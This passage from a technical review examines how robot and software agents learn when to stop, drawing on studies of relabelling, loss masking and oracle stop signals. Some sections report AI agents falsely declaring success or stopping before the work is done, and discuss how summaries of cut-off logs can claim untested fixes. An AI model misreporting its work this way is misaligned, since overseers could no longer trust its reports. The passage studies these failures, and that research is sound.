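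None of the experiments weakens the completion check, so they do not show how much of the gain depends on it. Much of the gain seems to come from using every goal achieved along the way. When the researchers relabelled only the final goal of failed attempts, success in unfamiliar rooms was 70.2%, lower than with no relabelling.

### Scoring how well each attempt fits a proposed label

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check. It builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a robot attempts the same instruction several times, eight in these experiments, and learns from the attempts that score above the group's average. If all eight fail, the robot learns nothing from them because their scores don't differ.

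When a group's average reward is below 0.8, Xu and colleagues pick one failed attempt and give a vision-language model its video and a list of the objects in the scene. The model writes an instruction that describes what the robot did, or answers "Nothing" if the robot never touched an object. In a separate query, it scores every attempt in the group against the new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for uncertain cases.

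The contact requirement excludes a robot that hovers near a cup, but not one that tilts the cup without lifting it. If the model described the tilt as "pick up the cup", the second query could still catch the error, but the same model answers both queries and may well make the same mistake twice.

The score of 0.5 also gives limited protection, because a doubtful attempt can still score above average. Suppose two of eight attempts score 1, one doubtful attempt scores 0.5 and five score 0. The average is 0.31, so training makes the doubtful attempt's actions more likely, with about a quarter of the weight of a clear success. If that attempt ended with the fingers half closed, the robot would learn a little from it as an example of picking up the cup.

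In simulation, the method matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the attempts. On a real robot arm learning to put a green container in a bowl, success rose from 0% to 56% after 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO alone. Removing any one of the object list, the "Nothing" option or the "unsure" option reduced the gains in simulation. These ablations measure how fast the robot learns, not how often the model accepts an unfinished action, so the "unsure" option may help mainly with other errors.

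Another test shows that the labels have to match the behaviour. The researchers swapped the proposed instructions between groups of attempts and left the attempts and their scores unchanged. Success at closing a microwave fell from 94% to 0%. A swapped label is far more wrong than one that comes slightly too early, so this drop is an upper limit on the harm cut windows would do.

### Outcome labels and cuts at subgoals

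*Innata-0* (2026), which describes a robot system from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, uses more detailed annotations. A vision-language model divides each recording wherever the robot's goal changes and gives each subtask an observable condition for judging whether it is complete. For the coding agent, a suitable condition would be that a search finds no remaining use of the old name.

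Repeated attempts at the same goal stay in one interval if the robot eventually succeeds. In the paper's example, a robot misses a piece of bread twice and then grasps it. The first five seconds form a single interval, labelled as picking up the bread after two missed attempts. If the model labelled each attempt as a separate "pick up the bread" segment, the first two segments would end before the robot had picked up the bread. However, a policy trained on the whole interval may also imitate the misses.

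Each interval also gets a behaviour label, such as success, failure, or success after a retry. The overall outcome can be "uncertain" if the footage does not show enough to judge it, which is distinct from a task that is visibly unfinished. When the developers remove part of a recording, they split it there so that no training target crosses the gap. The last frame before the gap can stay in the data without an action to predict, so training can treat the gap as a truncation.

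The example uses one image per second, and the paper notes that the spacing between images limits how precise the boundaries can be. A grasp can easily start and finish between two images. On the simulated benchmark RoboCasa365, the system's robot policy completed 60.2% of tasks. This result also depends on the policy's architecture and training data, so it cannot show what the annotation rules contribute or how often the outcome labels are wrong.

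In *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*, Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues cut recordings at subgoals with a method called TREAD. A vision-language model takes the first frame and the original instruction and lists the subtasks needed. It then processes the video and outputs the second at which each subtask starts and ends. Finally, it rewrites the instructions in more varied language. The researchers had the model list the subtasks first because it segmented the video poorly when prompted to do so directly.

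The labels can be very specific. For one recording of a robot putting a mug on a plate, the model lists grasping, lifting, moving and placing the mug as separate subtasks. A segment labelled "grasp the white mug" can therefore safely end before the lift. But because the model lists the subtasks before marking where each one ends, it may mark an end for a subtask even if the robot dropped the mug. This risk is small with successful demonstrations and larger with recordings of failed attempts.

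Kuramshin and colleagues' method turned 82 simulated tasks into 146 subtasks. They report that policies trained on the original demonstrations plus the new segments did better on unseen tasks and instructions. For tasks with two goals, they separately count attempts that achieve only one. This count could reveal subgoals left undone, but a policy can miss a goal for many reasons besides a misplaced segment boundary.

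### How Echo distinguishes a stop from an interruption

Liu and colleagues designed their robot policy, Echo, to learn when to stop from the ends of segments without treating every end as a stop. Five times a second, Echo predicts a chunk of 60 actions, along with a stop signal and a failure signal for each position in the chunk. It then averages each signal over the chunk. If the average stop signal is at least 0.5, the attempt is over, and the failure signal indicates whether the robot succeeded. A high failure signal with a low stop signal means something has gone wrong but the robot can still recover.

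The training targets for the stop signal come from the padding, the copies of the last action that fill a chunk running past the end of its segment. If $T$ is the last recorded step, position $i$ of a chunk that starts at step $t$ is padding when $t + i > T$:

$$p_{t,i} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t+i \le T \\ 1 & \text{if } t+i > T. \end{cases}$$

In a successful demonstration, the stop target is $p_{t,i}$. If 20 recorded actions remain, the target is 0 at the first 20 positions and 1 at the other 40. People mark the boundaries between subtasks by hand, but they don't have to annotate progress frame by frame.

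This target would be wrong for a segment that ends for another reason, so Liu and colleagues treat four kinds of segment differently.

| Segment | Actions the policy imitates | Stop target in the padding |
|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstration | All, including the padding | Stop |
| Attempt that fails for good | None | Stop |
| Attempt up to an operator's takeover | None | Continue |
| Operator's recovery | Recorded actions only | None |

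If a cup slips while the robot's fingers are half closed around it and an operator takes over, the segment before the takeover ends with an unfinished grasp. The policy learns from the segment's padding that this is not a place to stop. Such segments are correctly labelled unfinished attempts, which Heidarivincheh and colleagues lacked when they trained their completion detector only on complete recordings. Play Segmentation uses artificially shortened segments for a similar purpose.

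The operator then corrects the grasp. The recovery segment may end as soon as the cup is secure, or only after the operator has finished the whole task. Because its end could mean either, Liu and colleagues mask the padded positions out of the loss for both the actions and the stop signal. The policy then gets neither "stop" nor "continue" as a target in the padding, which is meant to keep it from learning to stop prematurely. They still train the failure signal on the whole chunk, with a target that falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the recovery.

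The mask affects a large part of the data, since training samples recovery segments as often as successful demonstrations. If recovery padding counted as "stop", about half of the stop examples could come from segments that may end before the task is finished.

A perfect prediction of these targets would reach the 0.5 threshold when half of the chunk is padding, with 30 recorded actions still to come. The policy could stop early if operators end their recordings as soon as the task is complete. If they keep recording for a while afterwards, all 30 actions may come after completion.

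### What Echo's results can and cannot show

Liu and colleagues compared Echo with $\pi_{0.5}$, the vision-language-action model it builds on, and trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on the same successful and recovery demonstrations. Each score is an average over 30 trials, on a scale from 0 to 10. The last two columns show how often Echo correctly classified moments during a task and moments after the task was successfully completed.

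| Task | $\pi_{0.5}$ score | Echo score | Correct during the task | Correct after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert Flower | 5.67 | 8.33 | 99.96% | 77.25% |
| Capsule Toy | 8.40 | 8.57 | 100.00% | 68.02% |
| Insert Pen | 6.87 | 8.60 | 100.00% | 77.17% |
| Make Tanghulu (skewer a fruit) | 4.33 | 5.33 | 99.96% | 78.60% |
| Open Drawer | 5.40 | 7.90 | 99.79% | 66.06% |

The gains on Insert Flower and Open Drawer are the clearest. Those on Capsule Toy and Make Tanghulu are small enough to be chance.

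In the classification results, Echo almost never indicated that a task was over while it was still in progress, but it was often slow to recognise success. With one second to recognise the outcome after a Capsule Toy attempt, it scored 26.7 out of 100, and with three seconds it scored 100. The policy therefore did not learn from the ends of its training segments to declare success too early on these tasks.

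However, the recovery mask may not be the reason. Liu and colleagues tested changes to Echo's architecture, its thresholds and the number of failed attempts in the training data, but did not train a version without the mask. Echo also learns the difference between stopping and continuing from the successful demonstrations and the segments before takeovers, which might be enough without the mask.

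One architecture test also suggests another cause for the higher scores. When the researchers prevented the actions from using the stop and failure signals, the score on Insert Flower fell close to that of $\pi_{0.5}$, even though the padding rules stayed the same. The original gain on this task came entirely from flower positions outside the training range, where the score rose from 2.00 to 8.00. At familiar positions, it fell slightly, from 9.33 to 8.67. This fits the researchers' explanation that the signals help the robot correct its mistakes.

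The appendix describes a simulated version in which recovery padding counts as "stop", with no mask. It completed 34.8% of 4,500 trials, compared with 32.7% for $\pi_{0.5}$. This small gain does not show that the mask is unnecessary, because the stop signal did not end any of the simulated attempts, so a false stop could not cut one short. The researchers also had no masked version to compare it with.

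### Ending supervision where valid behaviour ends

*ESI* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a robot policy. The language model, GPT-6 Astra, chooses a subtask such as "Left arm: Grasp red block" and can accept or correct the actions the policy proposes. After each round of attempts, the policy trains on the actions that worked, including corrections and useful parts of failed attempts. In each of three rounds, nearly half of the possible starting points for training windows came from attempts that eventually failed.

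A language model judges which actions in the log were effective. It can use feedback from after each action, which gives it some of the later evidence that a cut window would lack. Cai and colleagues exclude failed and uncertain behaviour, then take windows of 50 steps from what remains.

If only the first $L$ steps of a window are valid, the mask is $m_k = 1$ for $k < L$ and $0$ afterwards. With $\ell_k$ as the error in the action at position $k$, the loss for the window is

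$$\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{49} m_k\,\ell_k}{\sum_{k=0}^{49} m_k}.$$

The masked positions do not count towards the loss, so the policy is never trained to predict a copied action after the valid behaviour ends. Later steps in the same window stay masked even if they are valid again.

The instruction needs separate treatment, because each window has only one, and the subtask may change partway through. Language model decisions cover short runs of steps. Let $[a, b)$ be the last decision under a given subtask label, including step $a$ but not step $b$. A window that starts at step $t$ keeps the label if

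$$t < a + \left\lceil \frac{b-a}{2} \right\rceil.$$

A window that starts after a subtask's midpoint uses only the instruction for the whole task, so that a subtask label isn't attached to a window that contains little of that subtask. In the first round, Cai and colleagues added the subtask labels after the attempts and used a slightly different rule. In a segment of at least 50 steps, a window kept the label if at least 25 steps remained.

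A recorded attempt at arranging digits illustrates the mask and the midpoint rule. The language model aligns the robot's left hand with the digit 3 in steps 319 to 331. The policy makes a useful adjustment in steps 332 to 346, and then the attempts to grasp and lift the digit fail. Valid behaviour therefore ends at step 347. The last decision under the alignment label is $[324, 332)$, so the midpoint is step 328.

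| | Window from step 319 | Window from step 328 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Whole task, plus "Left arm: Align with digit 3." | Whole task only |
| Actions the policy learns from | 28 | 19 |
| Masked positions | 22 | 31 |

The window from step 328 loses its subtask label because it starts exactly at the midpoint. It would contain only four steps of the original alignment, followed by 15 steps after the subtask changed. Valid behaviour resumes at step 373, but the last five positions of this window remain masked. Without the mask, the policy would train on the failed grasps. If the developers padded the window instead, the policy would learn to hold still just before a grasp.

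The window from step 319 keeps its label even though 15 of its 28 supervised actions come after the subtask changed. This error teaches the policy to continue past the alignment rather than stop early. The policy also has no stop output, so it could only learn to stop early through the actions themselves.

ESI's average success rate on ten simulated tasks was 49.4%, compared with 29.7% for the same two models before the improvements. On a subset of 100 cases, restoring the original robot policy lowered success from 52% to 29%. But restoring that policy removes everything it learned from the new data, along with any effect of the mask. Cai and colleagues also changed the language model's guidance and the wording of subtasks, and drew the test scenes from the set they had used to collect data. They did not compare policies trained on the same windows with and without the mask.

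The window rules also discard some successful behaviour. Cai and colleagues keep a window with fewer than 50 valid steps only if it has at least 15 and the language model was in control near the end of the valid interval. If the robot policy succeeds on its own in 40 steps and the next steps are invalid, those 40 steps produce no training window. Dividing by the number of valid steps gives each action in a shorter window more weight. An action in the window from step 328 counts about 2.6 times as much as one in a full window, so mistakes about where valid behaviour ends may matter more too.

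### Explicit boundaries at the start of a skill

In "boundary-aware policy learning", Fang and colleagues use "boundary" in a different sense, to mean the set of states from which a robot policy can reliably carry out a command. This corresponds to an option's initiation set. They tell their agent to position the gripper 8 to 12 cm above the grasp point before handing control to the policy, which matches where the training segments begin. Each call to the policy lasts at most four action chunks.

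The researchers tested the policy and these handoff rules separately, in 50 simulated tasks with randomised scenes.

| | Policy trained on whole tasks | Policy trained on contact segments |
|---|---|---|
| Without the handoff rules | 72.0% | 93.0% |
| With the handoff rules | 86.0% | 98.4% |

The handoff rules helped both policies. They include approaching the object, handing over a single short action and checking the result, so even the gain from 72.0% to 86.0% is not due only to an explicit starting boundary. Because the two policies also build on different models, the gain from 72.0% to 93.0% cannot be credited to the training segments alone.

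In these simulated tasks, a scripted expert performed each contact segment, such as picking up a stapler, as a separate demonstration, so this comparison does not test where segments should end. Recording segments separately avoids cutting them from longer recordings, but it requires a script or an operator for every skill.

Fang and colleagues later trained on complete attempts by their own system. An agent marked segments as useful or suboptimal, but deleting the suboptimal ones would have made the robot appear to jump between positions. They instead had the system perform the task again, using the useful segments as a guide, and trained on the new recording. Together with further changes to how the agent used the policy, this lowered the cost per attempt by 41.3% on average without reducing success. Re-recording also removed retries, which the researchers acknowledge could have taught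 the policy how to recover from mistakes.

### Choosing between discarding, masking and "continue" labels

In one version of the earlier worked example, which uses invented data, 30 of 100 windows end too early, at various steps. These windows contain 195 of the 895 recorded actions, all of them correct. Discarding the windows would lose 22% of the actions, while masking only the false stop labels would keep them all.

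Masking can help even if a checker misses many of the cuts. In the version where 60 of the 100 windows end at step 7, the agent learns to stop there with a probability of 0.6. If a checker finds half of the cuts and the developers mask their stop labels, 30 windows are still labelled "stop" at step 7 and 40 are labelled "continue", so the probability falls to 0.43. If the developers label the detected ends "continue" instead, it falls to 0.30. Either change would prevent an early stop in an agent with a stopping threshold of 0.5.

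"Continue" labels are riskier than masking when the checker mistakes a finished action for an unfinished one. If it wrongly flagged 60% of the complete windows, masking would leave only 16 examples of stopping at step 10 and none of continuing, so the agent would still learn to stop. With "continue" labels, the probability of stopping would fall to 0.4, and the agent with the threshold would keep going after picking up the cup.

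If no windows are complete, "continue" labels are better than masking. Suppose all 100 windows end at step 7 and the developers mask every stop label. The agent then has no evidence about whether to stop there, so its behaviour depends on what it has learned from other instructions. Labelling those ends "continue" would provide that evidence, but the agent would still have no example of how to finish the grasp or when to stop afterwards. The developers would need to recover the missing steps from the original recording or record the action again.

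## Measurements of when trained robots stop

Researchers have tested several simulated robots with an oracle stop signal, the comparison suggested above for distinguishing robots that can't do a task from robots that stop at the wrong time. If nothing else changes, the improvement over the robot's learned stopping rule is the performance lost to bad stopping. This includes late stops as well as early ones, since a robot that continues after finishing can run out of time or undo its work.

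The improvement also depends on how well the robot does everything else. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the robot can carry out each one with probability $q$, and its learned rule then ends the step at the right time with probability $s$. If any error ruins the task, the robot succeeds with probability $(qs)^n$ under its own rule and $q^n$ with the oracle, so the gain is

$$q^n\,(1 - s^n).$$

With five steps and $s = 0.9$, a robot with $q = 0.95$ improves from 46% to 77%. A robot with $q = 0.5$ and the same stopping rule improves only from 2% to 3%. A small gain can therefore mean either that a robot already stops well or that it rarely gets far enough for stopping to matter.

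Some oracles supply more than a stop signal. In one test in *PAIR* (2026), which studies simulated household robots, the oracle also provides the plan and sends the robot back to an earlier subtask if something has undone that subtask's result. A gain from such an oracle would reflect both better stopping and better planning.

A robot can do worse on some steps with an oracle than with a learned stopping rule. *GraphPoint* (Luo and Wang, 2026) trained a simulated robot on single actions, such as putting a bowl on a stove, and tested it on sequences of three. Under the learned rule, the robot moves to the next action when its predicted progress exceeds 0.9 twice in a row. It completed 38.3% of sequences with this rule and 50.8% with the oracle, which is the simulator's success signal. But it completed the first two steps more often with the learned rule (86.7%) than with the oracle (82.5%).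 In one sequence, it completed those two steps in 8 of 20 trials with the learned rule and 2 of 20 with the oracle. These samples are small, but the difference could be real. The simulator's signal may arrive the moment an object meets the success condition, whereas waiting for two predictions gives the object time to settle.

### A robot that stops badly

The clearest case of bad stopping hurting a robot's performance comes from *RMBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of nine simulated tasks in which a two-armed robot has to remember earlier events. Four of the tasks require several memories. In one of these, Blocks Ranking Try, the robot repeatedly arranges coloured blocks and presses a button until it finds the right order.

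The researchers' own system, Mem-0, divides these four tasks into subtasks. A planning model outputs the next subtask, a policy carries it out, and a classifier predicts whether it has ended. The researchers replaced the classifier with the simulator's completion signal and ran 100 trials of each task.

| Task | Learned classifier | Oracle stop signal |
|---|---|---|
| Battery Try | 28% | 30% |
| Blocks Ranking Try | 18% | 45% |
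| Cover Blocks | 68% | 92% |
| Press Button | 0% | 14% |
| Average | 28.5% | 45.3% |

The average gain of almost 17 points is larger than Mem-0's 9-point lead over the best competing system on these tasks. Chen and colleagues call termination detection the system's main bottleneck, but it isn't the bottleneck in every task. In Battery Try, better stopping barely helps because the robot mostly fails by grasping or inserting the batteries imprecisely. In Press Button, the robot still fails 86% of the time with a perfect stop signal.

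The classifier learns from frames labelled 1 if the benchmark's annotations mark them as the end of a subtask, and 0 otherwise. Each end frame counts ten times as much in training as any other frame. By the weighting formula given earlier, the output then crosses its threshold of 0.5 when the true chance that a frame is an end frame reaches 1 in 11. A classifier this sensitive is likely to produce false positives in the middle of an action.

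To compensate, Mem-0 switches only after the classifier has given eight positive votes since the subtask began. The votes don't have to be consecutive, unlike the three in a row that *SEES* requires, so occasional errors add up during a long subtask. If 10% of mid-action votes were wrong, eight wrong votes would accumulate after about 80 votes on average. The rule also does little to prevent early switching in a state that consistently looks finished. If the training labels had marked half-closed fingers as the end of a grasp, a robot that moved slowly through that position could trigger all eight votes there.

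### Missed endings and states that look alike

Most of the classifier failures that Chen and colleagues illustrate are missed completions. In Cover Blocks, the robot covers a row of blocks and then uncovers them in a given colour order. Sometimes it uncovers a block but the classifier misses it, so the instruction stays the same and the robot behaves erratically. In Blocks Ranking Try, a missed button press leaves one arm at the button while the other is already trying to move the blocks.

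Cover Blocks is difficult partly because the start of one subtask can look like the end of another. An uncovered block with its cover beside it is both the end of uncovering and the start of covering. A classifier needs the instruction and some memory of what has just happened to distinguish the two.

In Press Button, the classifier sometimes ends the subtask after a failed press and sometimes misses a successful press, which makes the robot press again. Both errors happen because a pressed button looks almost the same as an unpressed one.

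Early finishes also occur in Swap Blocks, one of the tasks that require only one memory. The robot has to swap two blocks using an empty space, then press a button to confirm. In some trials it presses the button after only one or two of the necessary moves. Mem-0 treats this task as a single subtask, so the mistake comes from the policy's actions, not from a switch between subtasks.

### A robot that already stops well

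Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve*, got a very different result with a system called Orchestra. They adapted five RMBench environments so that a single instruction lists 6 to 18 steps, and counted how many steps the robot completed in a row. The robot averaged 7.350 steps with Orchestra's learned stopping rule and 7.374 with the simulator's signal. The difference was no more than 0.15 steps in any environment, which could easily be chance with 100 trials in each.

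Orchestra uses a separate model, the progress evaluator, to estimate how far the robot has got with the current step. The researchers label each training frame by its position in a demonstration. Frame $k$ of $T$ has progress $k/T$, and they divide this scale into 11 equal categories. The last category means "complete", so in a demonstration of 110 frames it covers the last ten. When the evaluator ranks this category highest, Orchestra discards the policy's next actions and moves to the next step.

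As with *SEES*, a demonstration that ended too early would mislabel an unfinished state as complete. But each demonstration for these tests shows one short skill, so it is less likely to be cut off mid-action than a window from a long recording.

Wen and colleagues also compared three learned stopping rules with the simulator's signal, using 500 cases for each.

| Stopping rule | Early | On time | False switch at a timeout |
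|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no classifier | 1.2% | 55.4% | 43.4% |
| Progress evaluator, current image only | 12.8% | 77.0% | 10.2% |
| Progress evaluator, six images | 2.6% | 96.6% | 0.8% |

Recent images make a large difference because a single image of a block and its cover doesn't show which way the cover was moving. Although the yes-or-no classifier used the same frames as examples of completion, it switched on time in only slightly more than half of the cases. It rarely switched early.

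Small timing errors could add up over a long task. Suppose a robot attempts a 12-step task and carries out 90% of its steps correctly. It would complete 6.5 steps on average with perfect stopping, but only 5.4 if mistimed switches caused a further 3.4% of steps to fail. Orchestra lost far less than that, so either most of its mistimed switches did no harm or its timing was better in the full runs than in the 500 cases.

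Poor execution also limits what an oracle can add. In the Pick Up Object environment, Orchestra completed 2.11 of 10 steps without the oracle and 2.20 with it. On a real robot, Wen and colleagues attributed 87.7% of 65 recorded failures to the movements themselves and 6.1% to progress estimation. In their example of a progress error, the robot has put down a piece of bread but the evaluator doesn't recognise this in time.

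### Why the two results differ

The two experiments used different systems and different tasks, so both results can be right.

| | Mem-0 | Orchestra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the oracle test | Four, with repeated attempts or counting | Five, with 6 to 18 listed steps |
| Score | Whole tasks completed | Steps completed in a row |
| Stop detector | Small classifier that shares the policy's inputs | Separate model with 11 progress categories |
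| Examples of completion | Annotated end frames | Last eleventh of each demonstration |
| Visual history | Up to 30 recent images, each averaged into one list of numbers, plus the subtask's first image | Six images, compared region by region |
| Rule for switching | Eight positive votes | One prediction of "complete" |

The most direct explanation is that Orchestra's detector is already on time in 96.6% of cases, which leaves little for the oracle to correct. Mem-0 has access to more past images, but averaging each image into a single list of numbers can erase a small change, such as a button moving down. Orchestra keeps more spatial detail and marks the relevant objects in the current image.

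A mistimed switch probably also does more harm in Mem-0 than in Orchestra. Whenever Mem-0's classifier marks a subtask complete, the system stores the current image as the result, and the planning model uses these stored images to choose the next subtask. An early switch therefore records an unfinished scene as a finished one. Orchestra makes its plan once, from the instruction, so a timing error can't corrupt the plan in this way.

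Stopping is only part of the difference between the systems. Orchestra also attempted the original RMBench tasks. On the four in the oracle test, it averaged 65% with its own stopping rule, while Mem-0 reached 45.3% with perfect stopping. In Press Button, Orchestra succeeded 97% of the time. Nobody has tested both systems with an oracle on the same tasks, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the detectors and how much from the tasks.

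The results from a larger benchmark fall between these two. *LADDER* (2026) tests robots on 145 simulated tasks that require up to ten objects to be in the right place. The policies in its main comparison have no stopping rule of their own, so a separate program determines when to give the next instruction. When the program moved on after a fixed time, or whenever the gripper opened after a long grip, it abandoned between 33% and 43% of subgoals before they were complete. This fell to 3.4% when a vision-language model checked the result before the program moved on.

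Success rose much less, from 21.7% with the gripper rule to 25.0% with the added check. An oracle that supplied both the stop signal and the correct subgoals reached 29.6%. As in Pick Up Object, the robot often failed to carry out the step at all.

*LADDER* also tests how well current vision-language models judge whether a single subgoal is finished. GPT-6 Astra recognised 71% of finished subgoals and 86% of unfinished ones, while Gemini 3.7 Flash recognised 59% and 97%. Every model except the smallest was more likely to miss a finished subgoal than to accept an unfinished one. If these models were used to decide when a robot stops, they would tend to let it continue for too long, which was also the more common error with Echo's stop signal.

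### A completion head with hand-made labels

A stop detector can also be part of the policy itself. In the salad-packing robot that Yang and colleagues built, a small output layer called a completion head uses the same internal features $F$ as the robot's actions. It calculates

$$p = \sigma(W \cdot F + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability that the subtask is still under way. The training data contains 50 demonstrations of each subtask. These hand-labelled recordings continue after completion, for example with the arm held still, so the head learns from frames on both sides of the completion moment.

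The researchers trained the head either together with the rest of the policy or afterwards, with the rest held fixed. The head gave much clearer signals when trained jointly. On the salad task, the entropy of its outputs, a measure of how spread out they are, was 0.76 with joint training and 1.35 without it.

The original policy, which had no completion head and learned from recordings of whole tasks, often repeated subtasks or did them in the wrong order. The version with the head made no such errors and failed only in handling the objects. However, it also received a separate instruction for each subtask, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better stopping. An oracle test would have helped to separate the effect of better stopping from that of the separate instructions.

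### Reaching a goal and reporting it

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, tested 20 vision-language models on 1,000 tasks in simulated homes, such as finding an object or opening a fridge. The agent sees only what is in front of it and must end each task by reporting an outcome, such as "success" or "fail". One score counts the tasks in which the agent reached the goal, and another counts only those in which it also reported correctly.

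Two models that reach the goal about equally often can differ greatly in the second score. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4% of tasks and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%, but Doubao-Seed-1.8 also reported correctly in 37.1% of all tasks, and InternVL3.5-38B in only 17.4%. In about half of the tasks where InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal, it never reported, and mostly kept moving until its steps ran out. When the models did report correctly, they usually did so within two steps of reaching the goal.

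The gap between the scores is how much a perfect report at the end of the same run would add. This is a weaker test than an oracle stop signal because it doesn't let an agent continue after stopping early. Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of only 4.1 points, but it falsely reported success in 650 of the 1,000 tasks. Most of the effect of those early reports is in its low rate of reaching goals, 25.2%, rather than in the gap.

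Chen, Fang and colleagues measured how much progress each of ten models had made when it falsely reported success. Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of these reports came at exactly zero progress, meaning the agent had not moved closer to its target or changed anything relevant to the task. False reports at more than 75% progress were rare or absent.

An agent that had learned to stop from cut windows should make substantial progress before stopping early, and many of its early stops should occur near the points where the windows ended. If its training windows for "pick up the cup" ended with the fingers half closed, it would still have learned to reach for the cup and begin to grip. An agent that reports success before doing anything useful has probably misjudged the scene, or it may use the report as a default way to end the task. The researchers could not distinguish between these two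 explanations.

Most of the remaining false reports came partway through a task, often after the agent had moved part of the way or an interaction had failed. Some of these could be early stops that the agents learned. But the simulator can't show a half-finished grasp, because picking up an object takes a single command, and a task such as clicking on a named object leaves little room for partial progress. The ten models are also well behind current ones, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

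In another test, the agents received a signal when they were too far away to interact with an object or when something blocked their path. Claude Sonnet 4 then took an average of 10.8 steps instead of 6.8, and its rate of false reports fell by 23 points. Its rate of reaching the goal and reporting it correctly rose by only 0.9 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which already tended to report correctly once it had reached a goal, gained 13 points. An agent that stops too early may therefore gain little from continuing if it can't do the task.

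### Looking for the cause of a bad stop

Testing a robot with an oracle stop signal shows how much bad stopping lowers its success rate, whatever the cause. Cut windows are one possible cause, but Mem-0's results on Cover Blocks point to another. When Chen and colleagues removed the system's memory of each subtask's first image, success rose from 68% to 92%, the same as with the oracle. The classifier still learned from the same end labels, so those labels can't have been the main problem on this task. The researchers think the stored image drew the policy's attention back to how the scene looked at the start. Removing the image made results worse on Battery Try and Blocks Ranking Try, so doing so is not a general fix.

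Orchestra's evaluator likewise switched early far less often when it received six images instead of one, even though the demonstrations ended at the same points. In *LADDER*, many early switches came from fixed rules that were not trained on windows.

To trace an early stop to cut windows, researchers would have to compare the states in which a robot stops with the states in which its training windows end. None of these studies makes that comparison. It would be good evidence if a robot trained on many windows that end with the fingers half closed often stopped in that position. The controlled experiment proposed earlier would give stronger evidence if the oracle helped much more after training on cut windows.

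## Early stopping and unfinished edits in software agents

Comparing where an agent stops with where its training records end should be easier for software agents than for robots, because software agents' commands and edits are already text. But developers of commercial models keep most of their training records private. Outside researchers can still observe how agents stop, study the software that runs them, and add checks to see what changes.

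### How a record of software work ends mid-edit

A coding agent's log can end mid-edit for reasons unrelated to the task. The software that runs the agent may limit the number of turns (a turn is one model response and its result). The log may also reach the context limit, the most text the model can take in at once. Even if the run finishes, developers may cut its log into fixed-length pieces for training. Any of these cuts could fall after the agent renames a function but before it updates the code that calls it.

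In *NL2Repo-Bench*, Ding, Long and colleagues (2025) had agents build 104 Python libraries from scratch, using written specifications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 182 turns on average when there was no limit. Its score rose steadily as the turn limit increased from 50 to 200, then barely rose after that. Many runs under the 50-turn limit must therefore have ended with useful work still to do.

Logs of such tasks are also long. Ding and colleagues estimate that 180 turns produce about 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words), on top of a specification of almost 19,000. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained their models on sequences of at most 32,768 tokens in *Terminal-World*. Their runs averaged about 18,000 tokens, so most would probably fit within that limit, but a log of building a whole library would not.

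A cut like this doesn't necessarily teach an agent to stop, because a language model learns by predicting the next token, and there is no next token to predict where the record ends. The cut becomes harmful if the data-preparation software closes the unfinished turn with an end marker, or if someone adds a summary. In many agent frameworks, a reply that contains only text ends the run. A summary such as "renamed the function and updated its callers", placed after a half-finished edit as the agent's last message, would therefore be an example of stopping as well as a false label.

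A summary can also report a fix that nobody tested. Suppose the agent edits a file and notes that this should fix a failing test, but the log ends before the agent runs the test. A model summarising the log could easily turn the note into "fixed the failing test". Hindsight Supervised Learning labels only goals that the log shows the agent achieved, but the model reading the log still has to tell an achieved goal from an intended one.

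Reading the log may not be enough for this. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated judges with human experts on 50 runs of agents doing scientific research. Claude Opus 5, reading only the transcript, found 63.5% of the failures the experts marked. An agent that could also open the run's files and execute its code found 80.7%. The second judge also had a more detailed rubric, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference.

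### Failed runs in training data

Two training datasets from 2026 include failed runs. Cheng and colleagues collected 5,723 runs of an agent working in a command-line terminal and tested each run's result automatically. They trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on different selections of these runs and scored the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

| Training data | Runs | 8B model | 14B model |
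|---|---|---|---|
| Successful and failed runs | 5,700 | 15.7% | 21.3% |
| Smaller set | 2,300 | 12.4% | 18.0% |
| Successful runs only | 2,300 | 10.1% | 15.7% |
| All runs, with failed ones penalised | 5,700 | 9.0% | 14.6% |

Both models solved about five fewer tasks when trained without the failed runs. Some of that loss comes from having less data, and the gap between the two sets of 2,300 runs is only about two tasks, which could be chance. Penalising failed runs gave the worst results. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the many correct steps in failed runs, which the penalty also discourages. Cut windows also contain mostly correct actions.

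Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) describe the second dataset in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* Their final training set combines 12,800 successful runs with 2,500 failed ones. In a separate test, they trained Qwen3-32B on the failed runs alone, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 3.4% to 16.1%. Training on 8,100 successful runs from the same teacher model raised it to 20.6%.

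These comparisons sort runs by whether they passed the tests, not by why they ended. Running out of turns and wrongly declaring success both count as failures, but only the second leaves a false declaration of success in the data. The results therefore support keeping unfinished work in the data, but they don't show what agents learn about stopping from truncated runs. If each record included the reason the run ended, developers could keep the work and mask only the false declaration.

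Yang and colleagues also used a loss mask to test whether agents learn from their training data to check things. They masked turns in which the teacher only inspected something, such as a file or directory, but left those turns visible to the model as context. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. This mask removed about 40% of the turns the model trained on, so for a fairer comparison they masked equal numbers of turns in two ways. Masking inspections of files that the teacher then worked on gave a score of about 17%, and masking inspections at random gave 19.1%.

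The model evidently learned to inspect files partly from examples of this in its training data. It probably learns to run tests at the end of a task in a similar way. If so, records that end just before the final test would weaken this habit, even if all their labels were true.

### How agent frameworks decide that a run is over

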